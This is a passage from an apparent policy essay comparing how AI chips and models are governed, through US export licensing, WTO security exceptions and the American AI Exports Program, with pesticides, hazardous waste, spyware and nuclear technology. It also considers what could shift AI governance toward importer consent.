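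The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critic's account, traces the controls to earlier research on "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting the hardware it needs. Early supporters of the idea worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, including terrorists, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China. If this is right, safety worries help explain why officials chose to control chips, and rivalry explains why they aimed the controls at China.

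The strategic view had support in both parties. The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that the United States could not stay ahead of China through innovation alone and also had to deny and delay China's access to critical technologies.

The rules mostly fit the prediction about rivals and allies, since they restricted China but let Japan and Britain buy chips fairly freely. But the strategy changed under President Trump. Transformer reports that his adviser David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and the administration later relaxed its terms for selling H200s to China but kept the licences. The strategic view therefore explains the controls' targets and strictness better than it explains why licensing survived a change of strategy.

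### A law that needed no treaty

Licensing was quick to introduce. On 1 September 2022 the public learned that the US government had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the wider rules on 7 October, and parts of them took effect on 12 and 21 October, according to *United States Announces Export Controls*, a law-journal note. The whole sequence took about seven weeks, whereas the Rotterdam Convention took more than five years to enter into force after governments adopted its text.

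Speed would have achieved little if the supply of high-end chips had not been concentrated. American law could apply to these chips wherever they were made, and according to the law-journal note, China had no equally good substitutes.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the Commerce Department to identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, but by March 2021 the department had not identified any, according to NSCAI. NSCAI also complained that many allies had no legal power to impose export controls on their own and left such decisions to the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union. This helps explain why the United States moved before its allies did.

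The June 2026 order against Anthropic is stronger evidence that the available law shaped the policy. The order covered foreign nationals, including Canadians, so rivalry with China cannot explain its scope. Fear of the model cannot explain it either, because the order exempted Americans, who could also have used Fable for cyberattacks. Export law does explain the scope, because it gives officials power over foreigners' access to technology but not over Americans' use of it at home.

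China's ministries also proposed to control AI by adding entries to an existing export catalogue, which dates from 2001. Two rival governments with different political systems began with the export laws they already had, which suggests that convenience matters in more than one country.

### The security exception in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids members to restrict imports or exports through quotas or licences. Article XXI exempts action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and war or "other emergency in international relations".

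If the United States refused to license chip exports to a Chinese cloud company, it could argue that the chips would indirectly supply China's military, or that relations between the two countries amount to an emergency. China could answer that the company serves online shops and that an ordinary rivalry is not an emergency.

WTO members disagree about who judges national security claims. The United States has long held that each country decides for itself. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled that panels can check whether the circumstances required for the security exception exist. Other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had lacked the members to hear appeals since 2019, so those rulings never became binding.

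China filed a WTO complaint about the chip controls the same month. The complaint is not known to have produced a ruling, which fits the prediction that challenges would stall. But Article XXI, the security exception, covers restrictions on imports as well as exports, and Article XX separately allows measures that protect human, animal or plant life or health. Trade law could therefore have allowed importer consent too, so the security exception gives governments little reason to prefer export licensing, even though it removes an obstacle to it.

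### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also tries to increase AI exports. President Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, and CyberScoop quotes its aim that American AI technologies, standards and governance models be "adopted worldwide". The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's term "super intelligence".

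Under the programme, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a full package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires five layers: hardware (such as chips and cloud services), data preparation systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The Commerce Department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. Some groups may struggle to meet that threshold because Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, but the department can make exceptions.

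American diplomats present foreign governments and companies with a menu of packages that the department has approved. The group selling an approved package can also receive help with financing and faster review of its export licence applications, but approval does not guarantee a licence. If a Malaysian ministry chose a package that included a new data centre in Malaysia, the sellers could still need a licence for the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse it.

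The selection rules are openly strategic. They favor proposals where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern" such as China. No company from such a country may take part, even as a local subcontractor.

Foreign companies can join, but the United States decides how large their role may be. In exceptional cases the Commerce Department will let a foreign company supply most of the hardware, or the AI models, if it decides that this serves the American national interest. The company can play that role only in its home country, so a Malaysian developer might supply the model in a package for Malaysia but not in one for Indonesia.

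The department received 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It chose the first 33 packages on 16 November. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that a second phase would open on 30 November for companies seeking support for a single deal without offering all five layers. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counted 19 lead companies for the 33 packages, so some lead more than one.

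These figures are for offers rather than sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June, in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, that the programme could approve deals that the industry would have pursued anyway. The programme's effect on foreign adoption will remain unclear until researchers can compare what buyers choose with and without American support.

The timing shows how closely promotion and control go together. The department named the packages one day after the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access, and the announcement of that rule also included a promise to promote worldwide use of American technology. The department later announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

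American officials advertise AI to foreign ministries, which they would not do if they saw it only as a danger. They want other countries to use American AI on American terms, and licensing suits that aim because they can bargain with the power to refuse chips. Qatar's government took part in the decision as a customer seeking chips. Like the governments that ask for access at the UN, it had little use for a right to refuse chips.

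### Comparing five technologies

If one of the six explanations were enough by itself, it should also work for other hazardous technologies.

| | Where the main harm falls | Whether recipients want it | How concentrated supply is | Which model resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Farmers, consumers and wildlife in the recipient state | Many farmers do, but governments may want to refuse some products | High in the 1980s | Importer consent |
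| Hazardous waste | People near the disposal site | Some traders do, but many governments do not | Low | Importer consent, later with a ban on some exports |
| Spyware | People the buyer targets, often in its own country | The governments that buy it do | Low, with dozens of sellers | Export licensing |
| Nuclear technology | Other states, if the recipient builds weapons | Many governments do, mostly for electricity | Fairly high | Export licensing with international inspections |
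| AI chips | The supplier and third states, according to supplier governments | Most governments do | Very high | Export licensing |

Concentrated supply does not fully explain why AI governance took the exporter-controlled form. A dozen or so companies, mainly American and Western European, dominated the pesticide market in the 1980s, yet pesticides came under importer consent. Governments also license spyware exports even though spyware has many sellers.

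Concentration may still matter because it limits where a refused buyer can go. The pesticide companies were spread over several countries that did not agree on export restrictions, so a buyer refused by one government could often buy from a company in another country. A buyer refused American AI chips has no equally good alternative.

A suitable law is not enough either. The United States had the legal power to license hazardous exports in 1981, but President Reagan quickly revoked the order that used it. An agreed list doesn't determine which form governance takes, because nuclear suppliers have one and use it for licensing. But a consent treaty probably needs a list, while a licensing office can work without one, as the June 2026 letter showed.

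An explanation based on where the harm falls fits four of the five cases. The exception is spyware, which governments chose to control through export licensing even though much of the harm falls inside the recipient state.

Two explanations can fit all five cases. The first is that governments license exports they regard as strategic. Spyware fits if it counts as a security product, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have treated it since 2013. The second is that importer consent develops when recipient governments want to be able to refuse imports. Many wanted to be able to refuse waste and some pesticides, but governments that order spyware, reactors or AI chips usually want to receive them.

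The best test of the two explanations would be a strategic product that a recipient wanted to refuse. China's restrictions on H200 chips come close. The United States kept its licence requirement, and China refused most of the chips under its own law, without a consent treaty. That slightly favours the strategic explanation, but China is powerful enough to refuse imports without a treaty, so the case is weak evidence about Malaysia.

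Five cases can rule out a simple explanation but cannot prove one. Tossing a coin for each technology, with heads for licensing and tails for consent, would match all five outcomes one time in 32. If six unrelated explanations each had that chance of fitting by luck, the probability that at least one would fit is 1 − (31/32)⁶, or about 17%. The real risk is probably higher, because the person judging each case, for example on whether recipients "want" pesticides, already knows the outcome.

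### What could give recipients the decision

No government has yet moved AI from export licensing to importer consent, so what might cause such a change is a matter of inference.

Cheap, capable models from many suppliers could weaken licensing. In Commey's model of how people find substitutes for a withheld AI model, the rates at which independent sources provide substitutes add up. If each foreign supplier provided them to Malaysia at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait for a substitute would be two years with one supplier (1 ÷ 0.5) and six months with four (1 ÷ 2). Jenner & Block report that seven Republican senators warned in April 2025 that the diffusion rule would push countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

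If Malaysia had many suppliers, it would have less reason to fear exclusion and more reason to ask which models were safe. But nobody can stop downloaded model weights at a border, so it might rely on market-access rules instead of a consent treaty. Chips are much harder to make than models, so they could remain under export licensing long after models had become easy to obtain.

A serious accident could increase support for either importer consent or exporter licensing, depending on who suffered. The Koko scandal, a year before the Basel Convention, helped turn African governments against the waste trade. If a foreign medical model gave dangerous advice in Malay and patients died, Malaysia might demand test results and a right to refuse such models. If criminals in Malaysia used a foreign model to shut down Japanese banks, Japan would more likely ask the supplier state for stricter licences.

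An agreed hazard list could start with a narrow product, such as apps that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. EU negotiators have agreed to ban such systems, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily restricted Grok over similar images. If Asian governments adopted lasting bans, these apps could meet a two-region test like the Rotterdam Convention's. A list of models that help with cyberattacks would be less likely to lead to importer consent, because supplier states could use it to decide which exports to license.
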